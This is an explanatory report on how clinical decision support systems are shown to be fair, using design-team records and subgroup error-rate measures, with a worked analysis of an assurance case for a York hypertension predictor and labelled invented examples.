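# Evidence that clinical decision support is fair: design-team records and statistical fairness measures

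## Clinical decision support and what it means to assure its fairness

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a particular patient. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians have used such systems since the 1980s and now commonly access them through the electronic health record. Some systems apply a fixed rule, such as the age at which breast screening starts. Others use a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to earlier patients' records. Such a model can work well on average but badly for some groups, such as the very old or an ethnic minority.

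Developers who claim that an AI-enabled CDSS is fair usually offer two kinds of evidence. They use design records (documents from the development work, such as a team roster or meeting minutes) to show that a diverse team built the system, one whose members differ in demographic background, profession or lived experience. They also calculate measures, such as error rates, that compare the system's behaviour across patient groups. How well either kind of evidence supports the claim depends on exactly what the developer is claiming.

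### From a patient's record to a clinician's decision

An imaginary patient, a woman of 76 with an infection, is on a general ward at Stanford Hospital in California. The ward uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial model used by hundreds of hospitals. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works there. Every 15 minutes, a regression model turns 31 clinical measures from her electronic record into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that she will need the rapid response team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or die in hospital.

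The score affects a patient's care only if clinicians act on it. Stanford set the threshold for flagging a patient at a predicted risk score of 65. When a patient's score reaches 65, the system automatically sends her nurse and physician an alert with instructions to meet, work through a checklist of possible reasons for deterioration and consider preventive action. No specific action is compulsory, so they may change her treatment or decide that she is stable and continue as before.

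In the hospital's own validation work, a threshold of 65 caught roughly a fifth of the deteriorations the system was meant to predict, and roughly a fifth of its flags were correct. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but produce more false alarms, and clinicians already disregard many alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites earlier research in which they ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), a systematic review of sepsis models, concludes that successful prediction does not automatically bring clinical benefit, and that much depends on who receives the alert and what they do next.

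### Process, outputs and patient outcomes

Someone who calls the Stanford alert fair might mean that its makers developed it fairly, that its alerts are equally reliable across patient groups, or that those groups end up equally well served. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, worked with three clinicians and three patients with type 2 diabetes to draw up questions for clinicians to ask about any algorithm. One question, about process, is who took part in its development. For the scores that doctors use to track Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis in children, the participants were mainly clinician researchers and included no patients. That may help to explain why fatigue, a clear priority for patients, gets little attention. But only a comparison of outputs can show whether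 the scores are wrong more often for some children than for others.

In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) distinguish "model fairness", meaning similar performance across patient groups, from "outcome fairness", which concerns health disparities among the groups on whom clinicians use the model. They expect that improving model fairness will usually improve outcome fairness, but neither guarantees the other. Clinicians may rely too heavily on a model where it performs poorly, or dismiss its warnings, while careful implementation can compensate for a model that performs unevenly.

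The Stanford study is an example of outcome evidence. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just below the alert threshold of 65 with patients whose highest score fell just above it. The two sets should be much alike, except that only patients at or above the threshold set off an alert. For patients near the threshold, the alert and the meeting that followed it cut escalations of care (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and arrests) by an estimated average of 10.4 percentage points, with no significant fall in deaths. A claim about fair outcomes would need a separate estimate for each patient group, and even the overall estimate, from some 950 patients, had an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points.

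Unfairness can pass from one level to the next. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for the British public sector, give the illustrative case of a score that helps doctors decide who can safely go home. Poorer patients tend to have thinner medical records because they have had less access to care. The model treats a thin record as a sign of low risk, and the project team never compares its performance between groups, so doctors discharge some poorer patients too soon. Here a lapse in the process let through skewed outputs, which harmed patients. Harm can also arise without any fault in the outputs. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review of 23 studies, points out that a model may perform comparably across demographic groups and still worsen inequity if only well-resourced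 academic centres have it.

### Patient groups and error rates

Evaluators most often compare patients by age, sex, ethnicity and some index of deprivation. The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects a longer list of characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Hospitals rarely hold good data on all of these. Hoche and colleagues, for example, could not compare patients by ethnicity because the intensive-care dataset they used did not record it. They did compare patients by reason for admission, a purely clinical grouping, because they suspected that their definition of circulatory failure fitted neurological patients badly. Combinations of characteristics are even harder to test. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*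 (2023), the researchers tried to examine groups such as young Black women and found that many of these groups contained few patients or none.

Once the groups are defined, comparing them is mostly counting. The invented figures below show one CDSS, with one threshold, applied to two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 100 |
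| Patients with the condition whom the system flags | 150 | 75 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 900 |
| Patients without the condition whom the system flags | 80 | 90 |
| All flagged patients | 230 | 165 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has or will develop the condition, is 20% in Group A and 10% in Group B. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. It is 75% in both groups (150 of 200 in Group A and 75 of 100 in Group B). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the system flags. It is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 90 of 900).

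Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is 150 of 230 (65%) in Group A and 75 of 165 (45%) in Group B, so more than half of the alerts in Group B are false. False alarms make up a larger share of alerts in Group B because fewer patients there are sick, not because the system is worse at telling sick patients from well ones. Formal fairness criteria differ on which of these numbers should be equal across groups.

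Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. It cannot be calculated from the table, which only records whether the system flagged each patient. If a model is well calibrated in both Group A and Group B, then among a large number of patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in every 100 in each group should develop the condition. If 45 in 100 of those Group B patients develop it, the model understates their risk, and a threshold shared by both groups will miss some Group B patients it should flag.

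*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites an earlier study of hospital inpatients in which a widely used sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so it missed two cases in three and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Those figures cover all patients together, whereas a subgroup evaluation reports performance separately for each patient group. In *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* (2024), sensitivity was almost identical for men and women, at 36% and 37%, but it was 43% for patients in their seventies and only 24% for those over 86. A score that summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds hardly differed between the two age groups (0.86 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect), so an evaluator who reported only that score would have missed most of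 the gap.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, so that others can check it. It starts with a top claim, for instance that the deterioration alert is fair to the patients on this ward. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer breaks it into supporting claims, and breaks those down again until each is narrow enough to check against a document or a measurement. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a CDSS that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. The paper narrows "fair" to not discriminating against patients, and then to not discriminating against marginalised subgroups of patients.

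A warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. People tend to leave warrants unstated. If a developer offers sensitivity figures from last year's patients to support a claim about next year's, the warrant is that the two sets of patients are alike in the ways that matter. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, places warrants in the "arguments" of a case, as distinct from its claims and its evidence. Kaas and colleagues add that when readers need specialist knowledge to see the connection, the developer should write it out in terms a lay reader can follow.

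A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater challenges the claim itself. If the claim is that the alert is equally sensitive for all ethnic groups, an example would be a new audit in which it misses more Black patients than White ones. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence, such as the discovery that a third of the test records gave no ethnicity. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the inference drawn from it, since the figures may be accurate but come from another hospital with a different mix of patients.

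People who build a case generally want it to succeed, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for defeaters, which can extend to a full "countercase" for the opposite conclusion. *Defeater Cards* (2026) asks developers to record their reasons for dismissing or accepting each defeater, so that a reviewer can audit the decision.

### From safety cases to ethical claims

Safety cases come from industries where a single failure can kill many people. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) trace the British use of safety cases to two accidents. After the Windscale nuclear fire of 1957, Parliament introduced a licensing scheme that required a safety case, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led to the same requirement offshore. By 2016 the National Health Service in England was also asking for clinical safety cases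 for health software. Industries adopted safety cases because setting out the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, but Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with them than without. Critics blamed some of the weaker ones for a "tick-box" attitude to safety.

Applying the method to ethics meant changing the top claim. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, replaced "acceptably safe" with "ethically acceptable", meaning that nobody affected could reasonably object to the system's use in its intended setting. Burr and Leslie (2023), in *Ethical assurance*, made a similar change for data-driven technologies in general, and the work that Kaas and colleagues apply to healthcare developed from it. Fairness is an awkward top claim because, as Leslie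 and colleagues observe, it has no settled definition, so a developer has to say which meaning they are using before anyone can judge the evidence.

### Meeting records and calculated measures

Kaas and colleagues hold that the right form of evidence depends on the claim it supports. They suggest that documents and meeting logs may be enough to show that an appropriately diverse team took part in the design. To show that the system satisfies a chosen statistical measure of fairness, they point to calculated measures of accuracy. The developer has to calculate these for each patient group, not just for all patients together. Neither kind of evidence can support the other claim.

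The pairing is sound, but both are supporting claims, and proving one of them does not prove the claim at the top. Suppose an evaluation proves that sensitivity in the invented table is 75% for both groups, but staff act promptly on 90% of the correct alerts for Group A patients and only 60% of those for Group B, perhaps because they have learned that Group B alerts are so often false. Of the 200 Group A patients with the condition, 135 (68%) would get prompt attention because of an alert, compared with 45 of the 100 (45%) in Group B. The statistical claim would be true, but the patients would still be treated unequally, even if minutes also proved that members of both groups sat on the design team.

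The problem is in the step from the supporting claims to the top claim. That step needs its own warrant, that the supporting claims are together enough to establish fairness, and a missing claim is an undercutting defeater against that warrant. Porter and colleagues describe the reasons in an assurance case as defeasible because they justify confidence in the top claim only until someone finds a doubt that the evidence in the case cannot resolve. A developer could repair the example by adding a claim about how staff respond and supporting it with response times for each group. A reviewer could still reasonably ask what other claims are missing.

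## A published example: the fairness case for a hypertension predictor

Kaas and colleagues apply their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), to a real system that University of York researchers built to predict hypertension (high blood pressure) in people with type 2 diabetes. TEA comes with an open-source tool for building assurance cases. Their top claim is that the predictor is fair. They publish much of the reasoning a developer would need to support that claim but little of the evidence, so their fairness case is only an outline.

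### How the predictor works

To build the predictor, Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (*Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*, 2023) used Connected Bradford, a database of health records from Bradford in northern England. They kept only people with type 2 diabetes. That left about 476,000 records, too many to process conveniently, so they took a random subset.

The three papers on the predictor describe this subset differently. Ozturk and colleagues count 43,000 patients, and Kaas and colleagues count 42,000 patient records. Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, count 42,000 rows, each of which represents one visit. If the rows are visits, patients with frequent visits appear in the data many times, which could bias the model towards them.

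The database held more than 14,000 kinds of entry. The researchers kept the 20 that clinics had recorded most often, including body mass index (BMI), cholesterol and several blood counts. They filled in missing values with the average of other patients' recorded values. They labelled patients as high risk if their blood pressure, averaged over seven days, was above 140/90 mmHg, and as low risk if it was below.

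They then trained four common types of model (a naive Bayes classifier, a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine) on 80% of the data, and used a further statistical model to combine their predictions. They tested the combined model on the remaining 20%, measuring accuracy and Cohen's kappa for all patients together. In a clinic, a doctor would see "high risk" or "low risk" with an explanation, talk to the patient and decide whether to treat.

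### A question for every stage

TEA divides a system's life into design, development and deployment, with four stages in each. Kaas and colleagues attach a fairness consideration to every stage because they think developers usually leave fairness until just before deployment, when only technical fixes are still possible. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024), a longer report from the same project, phrases these considerations as questions. The table pairs a paraphrase of each question with what Kaas and colleagues report about the hypertension predictor.

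| Stage | Question | Reported about the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Design: project planning | Did a diverse team plan the project? | No record of the team |
| Design: problem formulation | Does the proposed solution suit the problem? | Some possible harms, but no record of who considered them |
| Design: data extraction | Did anyone check where the data came from, and how? | The name of the database and the filtering steps |
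| Design: data analysis | Did the team find and reduce biases in the data? | No findings |
| Development: preprocessing | Who cleaned the data, and how? | A clinician advised on variables; averages filled the gaps |
| Development: model selection and training | Are the model and training method appropriate? | The team chose models that are common in diabetes research |
| Development: testing and validation | How did the team choose its measures and benchmarks? | The software package's default measures |
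| Development: documentation | Who can understand the information about the model? | Scores for each variable's influence on the predictions |
| Deployment: implementation | Does the system fit existing working practices? | Not yet in use |
| Deployment: user training | Do users know what their role is? | Not yet in use |
| Deployment: use and monitoring | Who monitors the system, and who answers for failures? | Not yet in use |
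| Deployment: updating or withdrawal | Who can start an update, and what triggers one? | Not yet in use |

Kaas and colleagues call the map a proof of concept and do not present it as exhaustive. Burr and colleagues add that a full assurance case was not yet possible because the system was still in development. The researchers also acknowledge weak points in their own work, such as the use of popular models and default measures. They see nothing obviously unfair in either choice, but they say that a finished case would have to justify both.

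### Why the argument needs a diverse team

Kaas and colleagues want evidence of an "appropriately diverse" team at the first two stages, before anyone collects data. They expect such a team to notice harms that developers alone would miss. Developers might see the predictor as a second opinion that makes diagnosis more accurate. A more diverse team might foresee that clinicians could rely on it too much and lose skill, or that it could breed distrust in clinicians. It might also ask whether the tool entrenches bad habits, such as reducing a patient's complex biology to a single BMI figure. That concern applies to this predictor, because Ozturk and colleagues found that BMI influenced its output more than any other variable.

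Kaas and colleagues also appeal to epistemic injustice, the philosophers' term for wronging people by undervaluing, overlooking or misrepresenting what they say. Patients and clinicians who work with developers from the start can correct mistaken ideas about their lives before those ideas shape the software. Kaas and colleagues claim only that this can reduce injustice. Whether diverse teams have this effect in practice is an empirical question.

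In this argument, clinicians are also among the people the system could treat unfairly. A predictor that clashes with their routines makes extra work for them, and without proper training they have to teach themselves to use it. If a hospital expects them to monitor its performance, the case has to include a reason why that is fair, perhaps that the hospital pays them for it or relieves them of other duties. Clinicians could also take the blame when the whole system fails. Kaas and colleagues ask what would happen to a doctor who disagreed with the predictor and turned out to be wrong. Comparing error rates between patient groups would not reveal these problems, which is a good reason to involve clinicians early.

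### What is known about the team

None of this reasoning shows that the hypertension predictor had such a team. Kaas and colleagues publish no roster, minutes or decision log. They do report that a clinician advised at several points on the choice of variables, and Tom Lawton, one of the original study's four authors, worked for Bradford Teaching Hospitals. This is some evidence that the team included people from different professions, but Kaas and colleagues do not mention any patient taking part.

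Even the clinicians' role is unclear. Ozturk and colleagues write that they kept the 20 most frequent variables to save computing time. According to notes from the *Fairness and Health Equity Workshop (York)*, where members of the project discussed the predictor with outside academics, clinicians cut the list from 14,000 to 20 by judging clinical importance. Both accounts may be partly right, but they support different claims about who shaped the system. A decision log with names, dates and reasons would show who chose the variables and why. The notes also record a worry that clinicians disagree about which variables matter and have their own biases, so consulting them might only replace one bias with another.

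Even a complete roster would leave the claim open to dispute, because Kaas and colleagues give no test for "appropriately diverse". They do not specify which differences matter, how many people a team needs or how much influence those people should have. Suppose a roster lists three data scientists from different ethnic backgrounds and a hospital consultant. One reviewer could accept the team as demographically diverse, while another could reject it because nobody on it has lived with diabetes.

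A developer could avoid the dispute by stating a test in advance, for example that two people with type 2 diabetes and a practice nurse would help choose the outcome and the variables. This claim is narrower than "appropriately diverse", but a reviewer could check it against the meeting minutes.

### What the accuracy figures show

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the system classifies correctly. The combined model scored 95.25%, which sounds excellent. But the random forest on its own scored 95.04%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0000. Kappa measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds what chance would produce:

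kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

Chance accuracy is the accuracy the model would get if it assigned its "high risk" and "low risk" labels to patients at random, keeping the number of each the same. A kappa of zero alongside very high accuracy usually means a model gives every patient the same label. The random forest probably labelled everyone low risk, and was right 95% of the time because only about 5% of patients were high risk.

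If so, the combined model's performance can also be roughly estimated from the published figures. Its kappa was 0.2183, which puts chance accuracy at about 93.9%, so it beat chance by little more than one percentage point. Among 1,000 patients, about 50 would be high risk. The model would flag about 12 patients, of whom about 7 would be high risk. Its sensitivity would therefore be about 15%, and it would miss about 43 of the 50 high-risk patients. This is an estimate because Ozturk and colleagues did not publish the sensitivity, but it shows that a model can be 95% accurate and still miss most high-risk patients when most patients do not have the condition.

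Neither figure can show that the predictor is fair to different groups, because both cover all patients together. Even separate accuracy figures for each group could hide a serious gap in sensitivity. Suppose Group A and Group B each contain 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are high risk. In Group A the system flags 40 of the 50 high-risk patients and 40 low-risk patients. In Group B it flags nobody. It makes 50 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 95% in both, but its sensitivity is 80% in Group A and zero in Group B.

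The calculated measures that Kaas and colleagues accept as evidence must therefore include the quantity that the chosen fairness measure compares. If that measure requires equal sensitivity, the evidence must be each group's sensitivity. For the hypertension predictor, they do not choose a group-fairness measure or report results for any patient group.

### How filling gaps with averages can harm a group

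Ryan Conmy and colleagues report that each variable was typically missing more than half of its values, partly because clinics record different things and partly because some patients miss appointments. Any method for filling these gaps therefore affects a large part of the data, and it can harm one group more than another if more of that group's data is missing.

In an invented example, two groups each contain 100 patients. In each group, 20 patients will develop hypertension and have a BMI of 36, while the other 80 will not develop it and have a BMI of 28. The system flags anyone with a BMI above 32, so it would make no mistakes with complete records. But BMI is missing for 10% of patients in Group A and 50% in Group B, and these percentages are the same for patients who will and will not develop hypertension. The developer fills each gap with the average of the recorded values, 29.6.

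| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will develop hypertension | 20 | 20 |
| Those with a recorded BMI of 36 | 18 | 10 |
| Those with a filled-in BMI of 29.6 | 2 | 10 |
| Patients whom the system flags | 18 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |

Every patient with a filled-in value falls below the threshold, so the system misses everyone in that group who will develop hypertension. Overall accuracy is still 94%, with 12 mistakes among 200 patients. In a real model with 20 variables, one missing value would usually matter less, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor is likely to have several.

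Ryan Conmy and colleagues recognised that replacing missing values with averages could introduce bias, so they used bag imputation, which estimates each missing value with additional machine-learning models. In the example, this would help if the patient's other test results could distinguish a BMI of 36 from one of 28, but it would help less if there were few other results. A missing value can also be informative, since a patient may have missed an appointment because of another illness, and filling in the value hides that. Kaas and colleagues, writing a year later, still describe using averages, so a finished case would have to state which version of the predictor it covers.

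Filling in missing values cannot make up for a group that is absent from the data. Ryan Conmy and colleagues looked for such problems with a technique from the chemical industry, in which engineers apply prompts such as "no", "more" and "part of" to each input and ask what could go wrong. For BMI, the prompt "no" led them to consider an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension but no patients in the training data. "Part of" led them to consider patients with a very high or very low BMI, for whom filled-in values could produce poor predictions.

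In an assurance case, each of these possibilities would be a defeater to investigate. The researchers suggest that an expert review the database, although they admit its size makes this difficult. They also suggest that clinicians check each prediction by talking to the patient. They did not measure whether predictions were worse for either group.

### The framework since 2024

The same project produced a partial fairness case for a tool that measures scar tissue on heart scans. Burr and colleagues set out six claims and three items of evidence: a study showing that different users get consistent results, an operating procedure that the team wrote with clinicians, and the tool's public code repository. One claim is that the tool does not discriminate between patient groups. To support it, they report that 42% of the people in the input data were female, but they give no separate accuracy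 figures for women and men. They describe the case as "clearly incomplete". At the time, the tool was used only for research, not for diagnosis.

By 2026 TEA had grown into a public platform. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* describes an online tool for building cases, training materials and a section where users can share their cases. Since 2024 its funding has come largely from work on digital twins, computer models that mirror a particular real thing, such as a patient's heart. *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, an entry in a UK government collection of assurance techniques, gives the approach's main limitation as the time and organisational capacity it can require, because a good case involves many people and repeated discussion.

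In spring 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's *Case Studies* listed one healthcare example, a system that screens retinal images for diabetic eye disease. The institute's *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening System* argues that clinicians get explanations they can understand and check, not that the system is fair. Its *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers a starting template for arguing that digital mental health technology is fair, but a developer would have to supply the evidence. No complete fairness case for a CDSS appears to be public, from the institute or anyone else, though manufacturers and hospitals may hold unpublished ones.

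## Documentary evidence: what records of a design team can prove

Kaas and colleagues accept documents and meeting logs as evidence of an appropriately diverse team, but the published work on the hypertension predictor includes neither. A developer who had kept such records could use them to support four claims, each harder to prove than the one before. If the developer says that people with type 2 diabetes helped design a predictor, this could mean that they were on the team (membership), that they took part in its work (participation), that one of them raised a concern (objection), or that the concern changed the software (design change).

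A diverse team may notice harms that developers would miss, but this helps patients only if the team acts on them. The most important claim for a fairness case is therefore that the team changed the design in response.

### What each record establishes

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Team roster | Who belonged to the team, and when | Whether they did anything |
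| Self-reported demographics | How members describe their own ethnicity, gender, age or disability | Whether their background affected the work |
| List of professional roles | Which kinds of expertise the team had | Whether the experts had a say in a given decision |
| Meeting minutes | Who attended and what they discussed | What the minute-taker left out |
| Decision log | What the team decided, when, and its stated reasons | Whether those were the real reasons |
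| Patient-involvement report | How patients contributed, by the team's account | Whether the patients would agree |
| Model card (a short summary of a trained model) | The model's intended use and reported performance | Who influenced the design |
| Datasheet (a similar summary of a dataset) | Where the data came from and whom they cover | Who chose the data, and who objected |

Published team statements often combine several of these. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes a team of five people with expertise in computer science and AI and five behavioural-health professionals and trainees. The team met weekly and either piloted design decisions or voted on them. This is good evidence of professional diversity and some evidence of participation. But the statement lists no patients, and because it gives no tally of votes, a reader cannot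 tell whether the clinicians ever overruled the engineers.

The statement also lists the members' professions but not their ethnicity, age or disability. In a team of ten, publishing those details could identify individuals, especially if only one member is disabled. With the members' consent, a developer could instead show their individual answers to an independent reviewer and publish only the reviewer's conclusion. That protects the members, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer.

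A different weakness of patient-involvement reports is that developers can count the wrong people. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on reporting randomised trials, distinguishes patients who help design or run research from trial participants. By the same reasoning, patients are not members of a design team just because their records are in the training data.

### Who develops clinical decision instruments

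The largest body of evidence on who builds clinical tools covers only team membership. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined the 690 instruments on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that many clinicians use. Most are much simpler than a machine-learning model, with a median of five input variables. The researchers had no team rosters, so they used the author lists of the studies that introduced each instrument.

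By affiliation, 52% of authors were in North America, including 45% in the United States, and 31% were in Europe. The researchers estimated that 71% of the authors were men, using a language model to classify each first name as more common for a man or a woman. They excluded 125 instruments whose authors' names they could not analyse, for example because the papers gave only initials. They checked 150 authors against personal web pages and found usable information for 81, of whom the model had classified 80 correctly. The method is probably good enough for an overall percentage, but it gives no information about ethnicity, disability or experience of illness, and an author list can omit people who helped with the design.

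Obra and colleagues also found that 73% of the patients whose data went into the instruments were White and 55% were male. Men outnumbered women in the data for 242 of the 374 instruments with usable figures. The researchers consider authors' demographics less closely linked to bias than participants' demographics are. They did not test whether any instrument worked worse for a particular group, so both skews are reasons to investigate but do not show that the instruments are unfair.

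Whether 71% is too many men depends on the comparison population. Obra and colleagues used the world population, but a hospital might prefer its own patients. *Empower Diversity in AI Development*, an opinion piece by Karl Werder and three co-authors in Communications of the ACM, recommends that a team mirror the people its system affects. This is hard to do in a small team. If 4% of a clinic's patients are of Bangladeshi origin, their proportional share of a ten-person team is less than one person, so the team would either have no Bangladeshi member or rely on one to represent the whole community.

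There is no agreed threshold for how diverse a design team must be. CSIRO's *Diverse Team*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, lists gender, race, age, sexual orientation and expertise but sets no numbers. It is easier to recognise too little diversity than enough. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), software professionals named a homogeneous team as a warning sign of bias. Without a threshold, a developer has to rely on a test stated in advance.

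### Model cards and datasheets

If the data matter more than the authors, a datasheet may be more useful to a reviewer than a roster. It records why and how someone collected a dataset and what is in it, so it can reveal that a group is missing. A model card covers the finished model. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists the nine sections of the original template: model details, intended use, factors such as demographic groups, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None covers who took part in the design. A model card is therefore weak evidence about a team, but a sensible place to look for results by patient group.

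Model documentation often omits results for subgroups of patients. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documentation for 12 widely used Epic models, including the Deterioration Index, with 220 items drawn from 15 reporting guidelines. As of March 2021, the typical document contained 39% of the items that applied to it. All 12 explained how clinicians should use the model, but only four gave performance for any subgroup, and none gave a measure of statistical uncertainty. These figures are generous, because the reviewers gave credit when in doubt. They also predate changes by Epic, which added confidence intervals and details about missing data after discussions with the researchers.

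More recent documents have similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024, and only 15.5% of their public summaries reported race or ethnicity. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 91.3% of devices had no reported bias assessment. Companies may have sent the regulator more than the summaries contain, so a gap in a public document does not prove that nobody did the work. Outside medicine, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of 100 model cards covered architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's outputs).

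A complete model card does not mean that the model is good. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared documentation with performance for general-purpose models and concluded that documentation alone was not a reliable indicator of performance. In an assurance case, a complete card makes the model easier to check but does not replace checking it.

### Tracing an objection to a test

To prove that a person's objection changed the design, a developer needs a record that connects the objection to a different version of the software. The invented entry below is from the decision log of a team building a hypertension predictor with 20 inputs.

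| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 47, 12 March 2026 |
| Present | Two patient members, a practice nurse, a GP, two data scientists, an outside facilitator |
| Raised by | Patient member B, who has type 2 diabetes and works nights |
| Objection | People on night shifts miss clinics. If the system fills in our missing results with averages, we will look healthy. |
| Existing requirement | R12, version 1 (3 February): replace every missing value with the average |
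| Decision | Accepted. One data scientist disagreed because clinics would have to do more blood pressure checks. |
| New requirement | R12, version 2 (19 March): if four or more inputs are missing, never show "low risk"; ask the clinic to measure blood pressure |
| Test | T31: run both versions on past patients with no more than one clinic visit in the previous year |
| Result | 2 April: 50 of these patients developed hypertension. Version 1 had labelled 35 of them "low risk". Version 2 labelled 10 "low risk" and asked for a measurement for the other 25. |

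The attendance list is evidence of membership and participation, and the next two fields support the claim that a patient member objected. The two dated versions of R12 are evidence that the design changed. Without version 1, a reviewer could not rule out that the data scientists had planned to handle missing values this way from the start.

Unlike meeting records, the test provides evidence about the software itself. In this group, 25 fewer people who went on to develop hypertension would have been falsely reassured. The team should also have counted the extra checks for patients who stayed healthy, which worried the data scientist. The entry cannot prove that a team without patient members would have missed the problem, because an engineer might have spotted it later.

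A developer could also invent such an entry after a reviewer asked for it. In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 37 studies, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) warn that teams sometimes use participants' feedback to justify decisions they have already made. Software that dates each entry automatically and keeps earlier versions makes it harder to invent an entry later. A reviewer can compare the log with other dated material, such as the program code for test T31, which should be newer than the objection.

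Even honest minutes are selective. A minute-taker may leave out an objection that led nowhere, and the minutes will not show what a nurse held back in front of a consultant. One project in Rambach and colleagues' review held separate sessions for physicians and nurses for this reason. Using an outside facilitator and letting participants correct the record can also help. In *Patient and public involvement workshop to shape artificial intelligence-supported connected asthma self-management*, seven patient and public contributors worked with two facilitators and a researcher, who then sent everyone the report to review and add to its conclusions. The log should also include rejected objections and the reasons for rejecting them, because a log in which the team accepts every objection is hard to believe.

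### Why most records stop at attendance

Few published accounts come close to the invented entry. Rambach and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped to develop, test or introduce an AI-based CDSS. Physicians took part in nearly all of them and nurses in many, but therapists and other professions only occasionally. Nine studies described revisions made after clinicians pointed out a mismatch between the system and their own reasoning. Overall, though, the studies reported so little detail that the reviewers found it difficult to trace particular activities to particular design decisions.

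The timing of involvement partly explains this. Most projects consulted staff in a single phase, often by showing them a prototype and asking about its usability. By then the developers had usually decided what the system would predict and for whom. Clinicians influenced which variables to include, how to label data and how to display explanations, while developers largely chose the models themselves. A log from such a project might record many design changes, mostly to screens and workflow.

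In most of the studies, the teams did not explicitly discuss bias or discrimination with the participants. Rambach and colleagues found more direct concerns in only four, including worries about uneven performance across patient groups. If nobody brings up fairness in a meeting, even complete minutes will contain no evidence about it. Rambach and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have had these discussions without reporting them in their papers.

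Involvement also tends to end early. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies in which patients, carers or members of the public helped with digital tools for cancer care. Participants contributed to design and early development in 32 studies and to implementation in 10. No study involved them in governance or in monitoring the tool after its introduction. Only two of the 40 explicitly used AI-related methods, so the review is mainly evidence about health apps and websites.

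For most clinical AI, a reviewer will find no published account of patient involvement. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, includes an item on patient involvement. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* applied the checklist to 13 studies of chronic lung disease, one of which reported involvement. *A Scoping Review of the Photographic Assessment of Donor Liver Steatosis* found no information about it in six studies. *How common is patient and public involvement (PPI)?* (Lang, King and colleagues, 2022) found involvement in 618 of 3,000 health research papers, or 20.6%. Those papers all came from a journal that requires a statement on patient involvement, and the AI samples are tiny, so the figures do not prove that AI developers involve patients less than other researchers do.

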